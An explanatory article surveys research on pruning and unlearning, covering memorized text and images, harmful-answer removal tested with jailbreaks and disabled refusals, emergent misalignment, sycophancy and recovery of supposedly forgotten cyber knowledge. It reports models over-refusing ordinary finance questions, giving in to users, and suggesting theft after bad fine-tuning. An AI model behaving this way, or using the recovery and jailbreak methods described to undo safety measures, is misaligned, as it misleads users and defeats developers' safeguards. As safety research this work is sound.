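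The edit may make the model worse at arithmetic because the model memorized many sums, or because it calculates them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Average curvature would be low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them, and Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate. For someone deciding whether to use the edit, the cause matters less than the fact that a test of general fluency would not reveal that the model had become worse at adding.

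The overlap between memorized and ordinary text was visible before removal. At one layer, the half of the input patterns with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, but they evidently responded to ordinary text as well.

### Memorized images

An image generator can also reproduce its training data. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user's prompt. When prompted with some captions from its training data, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces nearly exact copies of the images paired with them.

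In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested two pruning methods meant to prevent this. NeMo removes neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorized prompt. The other adapts Wanda, reversing its usual purpose, to remove the 1% of weights in certain layers that score highest on memorized prompts relative to an empty prompt.

Given the original captions, the unpruned model copied 98% of a set of memorized images, compared with 20% after pruning with NeMo and none after pruning with Wanda. Kowalczuk and colleagues then adjusted the embedding directly instead of using the captions, taking 50 small steps to make the pruned model better at reconstructing a chosen training image. With these altered embeddings, the model pruned with NeMo reproduced 99% of the images, and the one pruned with Wanda reproduced nearly three quarters.

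The speed of the recovery shows that the pruned models still held the memorized images. After NeMo, a single step was enough to recover 73% of them. Speed matters because an embedding has 59,136 adjustable numbers, while the model's compressed version of an image has only 16,384, so this procedure could make a model draw anything. With 1,000 steps, Kowalczuk and colleagues made the unpruned model reproduce 100 photographs that it had not memorized. But this usually took around 500 steps, and after 50 steps at most 2% of such images passed the test.

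Pruning more weights with Wanda eventually prevented recovery. The table includes FID, which measures how much generated images differ, as a group, from real ones. A lower FID is better, and the unpruned model scores 14.44.

| Weights pruned | Images recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.86 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.17 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 |
| 4% | 17% | 23.07 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 |

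Much of this looks like damage to the whole model, since a model that generates poor images will also fail to reproduce its training images. Images of subjects related to the memorized ones degraded most. When Kowalczuk and colleagues tested paraphrases of the memorized captions, pruning to 10% sparsity lowered the score for how well images matched their prompts from 0.37 to 0.33. Prompts for images that were not memorized score about 0.35. The distance (FID) between images generated before and after pruning was above 80. Some of that distance may be desirable, because the unpruned model may also have copied training images when given the paraphrases.

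Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that the images are not stored in any small set of weights. For one image, they turned each of 100 random embeddings into a working trigger. The activations these triggers produced differed about as much as those for different memorized images. The weights selected with Wanda also varied with the trigger, overlapping by less than 0.6 in most layers, where 1 would mean identical sets. Applying NeMo five times, with new triggers each time, left 99% of the images recoverable.

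This is strong evidence against the two methods, but weaker evidence that no suitable set of weights exists. Both methods use activations to choose weights, mostly from one prompt per image, so they could easily find the weights that link that prompt to the image but miss the weights that every trigger for the image uses. A score based on gradients from many triggers might do better.

Kowalczuk and colleagues did succeed by fine-tuning the whole model. Throughout training, they searched for new triggers and trained the model to respond to them with similar images instead of copies. Only 2% of the images remained recoverable, and FID improved to 13.61. Stable Diffusion v1.4 is an old model, but it is the one with a large public set of known memorized prompts. In version 2.0, altered embeddings recovered all 32 images tested after NeMo and 53% of them after Wanda.

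### Training examples and whole classes

A model cannot reproduce most of its training examples, but their owners may still want their influence removed, for instance when a person asks a company to delete their photographs. The ideal result is the network the company would have if it had trained from scratch without those photographs. A network that never saw one particular photograph of a dog will probably still label it a dog, so better forgetting does not always mean more errors on the deleted data.

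In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary magnitude pruning can make unlearning easier. They zeroed most of the weights in one shot, without targeting the unwanted data, and then applied an unlearning method that takes little compute. One such method fine-tunes the network briefly on the remaining data so that it loses what it learned from the unwanted data.

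One study removed one class at a time from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. On the unpruned network, fine-tuning was the least effective of the four unlearning methods tested. After more than 90% of the weights were pruned, fine-tuning removed far more of the unwanted class and brought the network closer to a network retrained without that class. The study's approach took about 7% as long as retraining, compared with 6% for fine-tuning alone.

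Their mathematical explanation concerns gradient ascent, which tries to reverse training by raising the loss on the unwanted example. The reversal is inexact because the example changed the weights, and those changes affected every gradient that training calculated afterwards. Jia and colleagues show that the resulting error grows no faster than

η² t ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ σ,

where η is the learning rate, t is the number of training steps, θₜ − θ₀ is how far each weight moved in training, m is the mask, and σ is the largest curvature among the surviving weights. Pruning takes entries out of the distance and may also lower σ.

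If training moved 100 weights by 0.1 each, the distance is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. If pruning leaves only five of them, it is √(5 × 0.01), or about 0.22. The real reduction is probably smaller, because magnitude pruning tends to keep weights that training moved a long way. The formula also gives an error of zero for a network with no weights left, so it can't be used to decide how much to prune. In the experiments, better forgetting began to come with some loss of accuracy at 99% sparsity.

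The pruning method should be one whose mask depends as little as possible on the data that the network is supposed to forget. One-shot magnitude pruning doesn't use that data again, although the data helped set the magnitudes. Jia and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with a penalty that favours sparse weights, without pruning first, and report a 77% gain in how well fine-tuning forgets.

Targeted pruning can remove a class more directly. Pochinkov and Schoots score each neuron by comparing its activity on the unwanted data with its activity on everything else. They applied this score to a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The table shows the results for removing the rocket class. The last column gives the share of rocket pictures that an attacker could identify as training data.

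| Network | Accuracy on rockets | Accuracy on other classes | Identified as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9% | 89.8% | 98.6% |
| Retrained without rockets | 0.0% | 90.1% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 60.1% | 85.5% | 1.2% |
| Neurons pruned | 0.0% | 89.4% | 3.8% |

Pruning nearly matched retraining on all three measures. It did almost as well at removing the mushroom class, leaving 3.0% accuracy on mushrooms and 89.5% on the other classes. A class in an image classifier is easy to target because the network has a separate output for it and the owner has hundreds of clear examples.

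### Skills

Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons from language models to reduce their programming ability, a much broader target than rockets, while trying to preserve performance on the Pile, a large collection of general text. They measured how often each model's top prediction for the next token was right.

In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, pruning that lowered accuracy on code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on general text by about 5%. When accuracy on code fell by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Pruning could raise perplexity on code 64-fold while only doubling it on general text. The coding skill is clearly separable to some degree, but a model that has lost a fifth of its accuracy on general text is badly damaged. Some of this loss may come from the test itself. About a tenth of the Pile is code, and although text from GitHub was filtered out, any code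 left in the data used to represent general text would make the two abilities look more entangled than they are.

Closely related skills were harder to separate. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text. But pruning could remove the ability to recognise birds with little effect on recognising the other classes in ImageNet.

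The kind of neuron also mattered in most models. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, that Pochinkov and Schoots achieved between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons pruned | Attention neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

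Pythia was the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons and make it harder to remove, but they now suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. The models also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison can't establish this. Training two models that differ only in whether they use dropout would be a much better test.

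Toxicity is a narrower behaviour, and pruning reduced it with less damage to general performance. Pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama-2-7B, the share fell from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. The Llama result is less impressive because the original model produced only about 15 toxic comments in 1,000.

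### Factual recall

Orgad and colleagues used factual recall to test whether B-TAP, their method of scoring and pruning individual weights, could remove whichever ability they targeted. They had three models answer 1,000 trivia questions, then applied the usual B-TAP procedure to those answers, pruning by different amounts. At each amount, they measured the model's trivia accuracy and how harmful its answers were when they supplied the opening words of a harmful reply.

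The two fell together, roughly linearly, in all three models. When Orgad and colleagues targeted harmful answers instead, harmfulness fell steeply while trivia accuracy stayed high. They suggest that recalling facts relies on basic language mechanisms that many other abilities also use. At the least, the result shows that B-TAP doesn't cleanly separate every target from other abilities.

The ability to give harmful answers is a questionable choice of unrelated ability, though, because a high StrongREJECT score requires usable information, and a model that has lost many facts can provide less of it. Removing facts could therefore directly cause some of the fall in harmfulness. Measuring grammar or the ability to answer from a supplied text would have been a fairer test of separability.

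Averaging the scores also makes facts harder to remove, even if each fact depends on a few weights of its own. Those weights would matter to one question in 1,000 and get a low average score. B-TAP would instead remove weights that help with every answer, such as those that turn a question into a short reply, because their average score is high.

The curvature edit separated recall from other abilities somewhat better, since it harmed answers from memory much more than answers based on supplied text. It did not come close to removing factual recall, but Merullo and colleagues were not trying to do that. The contrast suggests that the straight line in Orgad and colleagues' experiment reflects their method and choice of comparison as well as how the models store facts.

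## Removing harmful answers, emergent misalignment and sycophancy

B-TAP could not remove factual recall without also weakening the ability to give harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues targeted harmful answers, most other abilities survived. They tested this mainly on three models trained to refuse dangerous requests: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They zeroed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights.

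### Harmful answers before and after pruning

These models refuse most harmful requests even without pruning, so a low rate of harmful answers to plain requests would be weak evidence that pruning worked. Orgad and colleagues therefore used jailbreaks, and in the hardest test they also disabled the models' refusals. If a model that can no longer refuse still fails to write harmful answers, pruning must have done more than make it refuse more often.

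The table gives average StrongREJECT scores (0 to 1) on 100 AdvBench requests. For each model, it shows the pruned version whose harmfulness fell most among those that lost at most five percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

| Model | Jailbreak, before | Jailbreak, after | Refusals also disabled, before | Refusals also disabled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
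| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

These scores make pruning look more effective than it is, because Orgad and colleagues used the same 100 requests to decide how much to prune. They also tested the models on 150 requests from another collection, HEx-PHI, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. With refusals disabled, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so about half of the harmfulness remained. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. For this test, the researchers chose versions that kept as much trivia accuracy as possible, which may explain part of the difference.

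Across four other families of jailbreak, pruning cut the harmfulness score by at least 75% in eight of nine comparisons between a pruned model and its original. The exception was an attack that relies on very long prompts, where pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.425 to 0.239. At one intermediate prompt length, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original.

Many of the pruned models' failures were not refusals. Some replies repeated a single letter or looped through half-formed warnings. The average coherence of Qwen-14B's replies to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly changed for trivia questions.

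Pruning the weights selected for one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. Orgad and colleagues took the AdvBench examples from one category, such as malware, and dropped any that also belonged to a second category, such as hate speech. They used the remaining examples to select weights to prune, then tested the pruned model on the second category. The weights selected for different kinds of harm also overlapped more with each other than with the weights selected for trivia questions. Writing malware and writing hate speech require different knowledge, so the shared weights probably support something more general, such as complying with harmful requests.

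The weights that mattered were few, but they were spread through the models. Orgad and colleagues tried pruning only the selected weights in a run of consecutive layers. In Llama, pruning within the right run of 16 of the 32 layers reproduced the full effect, but no run of eight layers did. In the two Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough.

### The cost to harmless requests

General ability declined a little. Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64%, its average on a group of reading and reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%, and its perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The changes in Qwen-14B were similar. Llama also became somewhat worse at following detailed instructions.

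The models changed much more on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of ordinary questions about personal finance, a subject in which developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them. Neither had apologised before pruning, but afterwards Qwen-14B began 73% of its replies with an apology and Qwen-32B began 46% that way.

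None of the standard benchmarks would have revealed this. The preservation data contained nothing related to safety, so nothing in it led B-TAP to protect weights that help a model answer delicate but legitimate questions. Adding such questions to the preservation data might reduce the problem, but it might also leave more harmful answers in place.

### Whether the size of the weights explains the result

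As a control, Orgad and colleagues zeroed tens of thousands of random weights, matched to the targeted ones in number and size. In three separate draws, this left harmfulness at its original level in all three models and under all four attack conditions, and general abilities stayed the same too. The drop in harmful answers after targeted pruning therefore depends on which weights are removed, not only on how many or how large they are. Magnitude is part of B-TAP's score, but without the gradient it fails to pick out the behaviour.

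Pruning random weights is a weak comparison, though, because most individual weights in a large model have little effect. Orgad and colleagues therefore also tried leaving the top-ranked weights alone and pruning about the same number ranked just below them. This reduced harmful answers, but by less than pruning the top-ranked weights did. The gap was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models, and it widened when refusals were removed. In Llama, pruning the lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative even near the top, where all the scores are high.

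### Separability and alignment training

Harmful answers might be easy to separate in any language model, or training might make them so. Researchers can examine this with OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The seven-billion-weight model goes through three stages of pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

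Orgad and colleagues pruned every version by several amounts. The table shows the largest percentage fall in harmfulness they achieved while losing at most five or ten points of trivia accuracy. They disabled refusals only in the last three versions.

| OLMo-3-7B after | Refusals intact, 5 points | Refusals disabled, 5 points | Refusals disabled, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 37.1% | – | – |
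| Midtraining | 46.4% | – | – |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

The first column overstates the trend because the models were not equally harmful before pruning. The version from main pretraining initially scored 0.70 on StrongREJECT and the one from preference optimization scored 0.28, so their falls of 37.1% and 98.0% are drops of about 0.26 and 0.27 points.

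The comparison with refusals disabled is fairer, since all three versions then started between 0.60 and 0.64. It shows that the effect of pruning changed sharply between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning mostly raised the model's refusal rate, from 46% to 96%, and much of the benefit disappeared once the model could not refuse. After preference optimization, pruning also weakened the generation of harmful answers itself. A ten-point loss is large for these models, however, because they answered only about 44% of the trivia questions correctly to begin with.

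Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates the mechanism for producing harmful answers in a compact set of weights, an effect they call compression. Training a model to avoid many kinds of harm at once could plausibly lead it to handle them similarly.

Results from other model families give mixed support. With refusals intact and a five-point limit, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 47.5% in the pretrained model it came from. Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 65.5% with refusals intact and by only 12.2% with refusals disabled, as the theory predicts.

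The pretrained Qwen models fit this pattern less well. Pruning cut their harmfulness by more than 93%, about as much as in the versions with alignment training. Orgad and colleagues note that these models already refused or gave warnings on 40% to 48% of the requests, and suspect that their pretraining data included examples of safe behaviour. They may well be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and Qwen's training data is not public.

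Model size also seems to matter. Among the Qwen instruct models, harmful answers were inseparable from other abilities at 1.5 billion weights, separable with a significant loss of those abilities at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. The OLMo stages differ in their data and in how much training came before them, as well as in alignment training. Isolating the effect of alignment training would require training copies of one model that differ only in that training.

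### Recognizing harm without producing it

A model that screens messages for dangerous content has to understand harm, even if nobody wants it to write such content. To test whether pruning leaves that understanding intact, Orgad and colleagues asked pruned models to judge whether requests were harmful and to explain why the harmful ones were.

| | Llama-8B, before | Llama-8B, after | Qwen-14B, before | Qwen-14B, after |
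|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognized | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The pruned models kept much of their ability to recognize and explain harm but lost nearly all of their ability to produce it. The damage to recognition was greater than Orgad and colleagues suggest when they call it minimal. Averaged over harmful and harmless requests, Llama's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 84% and Qwen's from 99.5% to 89%, on a test where guessing scores 50%. Nearly all of Llama's new mistakes came from calling harmless requests harmful, much as it became too cautious about personal finance.

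Orgad and colleagues got these answers only by supplying the first few words of the reply. Without those words, the pruned models refused nearly every request to explain a harm, whereas the original Llama had refused half and the original Qwen 1%. A company that wanted to use a pruned model to moderate content would first have to work around these refusals.

The weights selected for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm were almost entirely different, with any two sets sharing less than 3.3% of their combined weights. Even so, an ability could not always be removed without damaging others. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove detection from Llama, its trivia accuracy and coherence collapsed too. Pruning can also damage a model's safety behaviour, since refusals depend on particular weights as well.

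### Pruning without gradients

Si, Li and colleagues (2026) also prune weights to remove harmful answers in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*. Their method needs much less memory because it never calculates a gradient. They borrow the term "ticket" from the lottery ticket hypothesis and propose that models contain "unsafe tickets", small subnetworks responsible for unsafe behaviour.

They first collect safe and unsafe replies from the model itself. Then they give each weight a version of Wanda's score, its magnitude multiplied by the size of its input, counting only the inputs that occur while the model is writing its reply. The final score compares the two kinds of reply:

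score = |w|u / (|w|s + ε),

where u is the size of the weight's input during unsafe replies, s is its size during safe replies, and ε is a small constant.

The formula contains the weight's magnitude twice, but the two largely cancel. Suppose an input has a size of 4 during unsafe replies and 2 during safe ones. Ignoring ε, a weight of 0.5 on that input scores 2.0/1.0 = 2, and a weight of 0.05 scores 0.2/0.1 = 2. So the method ranks weights mainly by how much more active their inputs are during unsafe replies. The score doesn't show whether a weight makes the unsafe reply more or less likely, which B-TAP's signed score is meant to do.

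The method removes 10% of the weights from one weight matrix at a time and stops when about 3% of the model's weights are gone. The best version tries several sequences of matrices and keeps those that make unsafe replies less likely without making safe ones less likely. The table shows the results of this version. "Harmless refused" is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model turned down. A language model graded usefulness from 1 to 10.

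| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after | Usefulness, before | Usefulness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% | 1.2% | 22.7% | 46.0% | 8.07 | 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% | 4.3% | 17.7% | 25.3% | 8.78 | 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% | 3.8% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 8.90 | 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% | 0.7% | 40.2% | 43.0% | 7.40 | 6.97 |
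| Gemma-7B | 5.7% | 1.0% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 7.35 | 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, further fine-tuned | 20.2% | 3.7% | 43.0% | 24.3% | 8.61 | 7.13 |

Unsafe replies became rare in every model. Usefulness fell by about a point in most of the models, and Mistral-7B refused twice as many harmless requests as before, although Si and colleagues call the loss of general performance negligible. Pruning 3% of every matrix in a single pass worked far worse, lowering Mistral-7B's usefulness to 2.70 and leaving 11.2% of its replies unsafe.

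The main attraction is that the method needs little time and memory. A simpler version, which always prunes the highest-scoring matrix next, took less than eight minutes on Mistral-7B with 18 gigabytes of memory and cut unsafe replies to 1.7%. A long safety prompt eliminated unsafe replies without pruning, but the model then refused 59.7% of the harmless requests and took longer to answer.

B-TAP removes a share of the weights at least 3,000 times smaller, but the two methods were tested on different models and with different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. More importantly, Si and colleagues did not test their pruned models with refusals disabled. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2% after pruning, which could account for most of the improvement. In Orgad and colleagues' tests on a later version of the same model, pruning worked well while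 the model could refuse but poorly when it could not. Pruning also reduced the success rates of four jailbreak attacks on Mistral-7B from 46–54% to 1–22%, but a model can resist many jailbreaks by refusing more firmly.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For example, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-14B on bad medical advice. When a prompt then said that the user had had enough of their husband, the model suggested stealing from him to gain leverage.

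They tried to prevent this by pruning the model before fine-tuning it. They used three collections of 6,000 examples each, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each collection, they:

1. fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 of the examples;
2. had this copy answer the 1,000 remaining prompts;
3. used B-TAP to find weights that supported those answers but mattered little to ordinary instructions;
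4. zeroed these weights in the original model, which had never seen the bad advice;
5. fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

They then asked each model eight open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if a judge model rated it badly misaligned and reasonably coherent, and it fell outside the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, risky financial advice would not count if the model had been trained to give it.

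Pruning before fine-tuning made emergent misalignment less common. When asked about the unwanted husband, the pruned and fine-tuned Qwen-14B recommended taking a break or seeing a couples therapist. Pruning random weights of matching size did not reduce emergent misalignment. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers reduced it only occasionally, and by much less, so complying with a dangerous request and spontaneously giving bad advice seem to depend on largely different weights.

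The pruned models might have improved only because they could no longer learn the bad advice. To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues reused the 1,000 prompts with which they had chosen which weights to prune, and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour in the fine-tuning data. Models without fine-tuning averaged 0.54 or less. After fine-tuning, pruned and unpruned models had similarly high scores. The pruned models had learned to give the bad advice just as well, but they generalized less from it.

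The method can therefore contain the effects of bad training data, but removing the data is better. A model pruned this way will still give dangerous medical advice if someone trains it to. The method also requires a sample of the bad data in advance, and a developer who had noticed the problem would probably delete that data instead. But the weights selected for the three subjects overlapped more with each other than with those for trivia questions, so pruning with one kind of bad advice may offer some protection against others.

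The side effects were usually small. In Qwen-14B, however, pruning based on the extreme-sports advice significantly reduced scores on coding tests.

### Sycophancy and the use of evidence

Sycophancy was much harder to isolate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* studies factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The researchers suspected that this is one form of in-context updating, the generally useful ability to revise an answer based on new information in the prompt. A model should change its answer if a reliable textbook contradicts it, but not merely because a user says "I was going to choose B."

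They applied B-TAP to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 512 examples per model in which the model had given in to the user. The user suggested a wrong answer in half of these and only doubted the right one in the other half. The preservation data consisted of 256 general instructions and 256 factual questions without any comment from the user. They pruned 1,000 weights in each model, about one in ten million of those eligible.

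The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model changed a correct answer under pressure from the user. As a control, the researchers pruned 1,000 random weights with the same spread of magnitudes in each matrix.

| Pressure from the user | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Llama, random | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as the pruning examples | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 |
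| More natural wording, new set of questions | 56.5 | 38.6 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 33.6 | 54.7 |
| Pushback after the model has answered | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| An argument for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 | 72.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 |

Pruning the random weights never changed the rate by more than half a percentage point, so again the size of the pruned weights does not explain the effect. The reduction also held for wording and kinds of pressure that were not used to choose the weights. But the pruned Llama still gave in on more than a third of the questions in each of these tests.

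For Llama, a prompt telling the model to consider whether the user was right worked better than pruning in most tests, cutting the first figure from 57.4% to 21.8%. But it lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 57.0% to 35.9%, while the pruned model scored 57.7%. The prompt barely helped Qwen.

The researchers then tested useful updating by telling the pruned models that a reliable source, such as a textbook or an expert with a strong record, supported a particular answer. They measured how far this moved the answer's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. In the first row below, the model began with the right answer, and in the second it began with a wrong one.

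| Claim in the prompt | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Suppose Llama initially gives the right answer a probability of 1%. In the original model, a shift of 6.14 raises that to 82%, so the model would switch to the right answer after the correction. In the pruned model, a shift of 2.86 raises it to 15%, so the model would probably repeat its mistake.

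Pruning for sycophancy reduced Llama's movement towards a user's false claim by 35% and its movement towards a reliable source's true claim by 53%. By this measure, it reduced justified updating more than it reduced sycophancy. The result was better for Qwen, with reductions of 42% and 25% respectively.

The pruned models could still use information in the prompt. In another test, they inferred the meanings of made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" from a few examples about as well as they had before pruning. Pruning impaired only their use of claims about what the answer is.

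Selecting weights with reliable-source examples that contained no user opinions gave further evidence of a shared mechanism. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy set. The overlap was 1% or less for weights selected with trivia questions. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, the two sycophancy sets overlapped by 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so those are realistic upper limits for the overlap.

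If a weight helps to raise the probability of any answer that the prompt endorses, removing it weakens the influence of a textbook as well as that of a mistaken user. The model needs to judge better how much to trust each source, and pruning the weights that respond to sources can't improve that judgement. More than 60% of the sycophancy weights were not in the reliable-source set, so pruning only those might preserve some useful updating. The researchers did not try this, and they expect that separating sycophancy from useful updating will probably take further training.

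The link also appears in unpruned models. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a reliable source made the suggestion, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus was reluctant to accept good corrections as well as resistant to users.

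Other forms of sycophancy seem to depend on different weights from factual sycophancy. Pruning to remove factual sycophancy did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their personal choices. On average, the share of overly positive feedback rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen.

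## Whether the pruned behaviour is gone

When a pruned model stops showing a behaviour, pruning may have erased the knowledge behind it, so that the remaining weights cannot reproduce the behaviour. Pruning may instead have left the knowledge in place but removed the connections that turn it into behaviour. Or it may only have masked the behaviour, leaving both intact while something else, such as a stronger tendency to refuse, blocks the output.

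Suppose a model has memorized someone's phone number and no longer gives it after pruning. If pruning masked the behaviour, a differently worded question may still produce the number. If pruning left information about the number in the weights but removed the model's ability to output it, no wording will produce the number, but the model may still assign it a higher probability than three false ones. If pruning erased the number, the model should do no better on either test than a model that was never trained on it.

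| What pruning did | Reword the request or disable refusals | Ask the model to recognize the answer | Retrain on a few related examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked the behaviour | It returns | Usually succeeds | It returns quickly |
| Cut the route | It stays away | Often succeeds | It returns quickly |
| Erased the knowledge | It stays away | No better than a model that never had it | No faster than in a model that never had it |

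Real models can show a mixture of these results. A reworded request that brings back a memorized number proves that the number was still in the model, but a failed request doesn't prove that the number is gone, because a better request might have worked.

The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned to stop harmful answers mostly fit the second row. They could still recognize and explain harm, but they wrote far fewer harmful answers even when they could not refuse. The Mistral-7B model that Si and colleagues pruned may be closer to the first row, since it refused much more often after pruning and the researchers did not test it with refusals disabled.

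### Knowledge that a model has but does not show

Masking seems to be common in models trained to forget. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models after several kinds of unlearning aimed at cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the methods appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

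The usual test is WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 four-option questions that the model answers by picking a letter. A model that scores about 25% appears to have lost the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap also left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model that knew nothing would rank the right answer first on about a quarter of the questions, or somewhat more if the wording of the answers gave hints.

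Some of the methods made cybersecurity text act much like a backdoor trigger, setting off a disturbance that scrambled the model's internal calculations. These methods looked the most successful on the usual test. With other methods, such as gradient ascent, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output.

Small changes to the models could restore suppressed answers. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, and in several of them, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. Models treated with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, ranked the right answer first only 32% to 47% of the time, but cancelling a single shared shift in their activations raised this to between 72% and 84%. A score of 32% suggests that a model has lost almost all of the knowledge, so even the more sensitive test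 can make masking look like erasure.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, describes a similar disturbance caused by the unlearning method RMU. According to the note, RMU works mainly by flooding the model's activations with junk when the subject is hazardous. Removing the junk mostly restored the model's coherence.

Testers can also find hidden knowledge from the outside, by changing their prompts. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), Microsoft researchers describe models that seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests, but not when the questions changed and the prompts became more strategic. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, though this is a maximum rather than a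 typical rate.

Adding text to the prompt can help a model recall something, but it can also give the answer away. To distinguish the two, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) takes the added text from three sources: material the model should have forgotten, material it should have kept, and Wikipedia. If the model answers correctly only when given the material it should have forgotten, it may be copying from the prompt, but if general text on the subject is enough, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

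All this evidence comes from models trained to forget, and it may not apply to pruning. Pruning only sets weights to zero, so it is less able to create new interference that hides a behaviour. But it can still mask a behaviour by removing weights that normally suppress refusals, which Orgad and colleagues think happened in their models.

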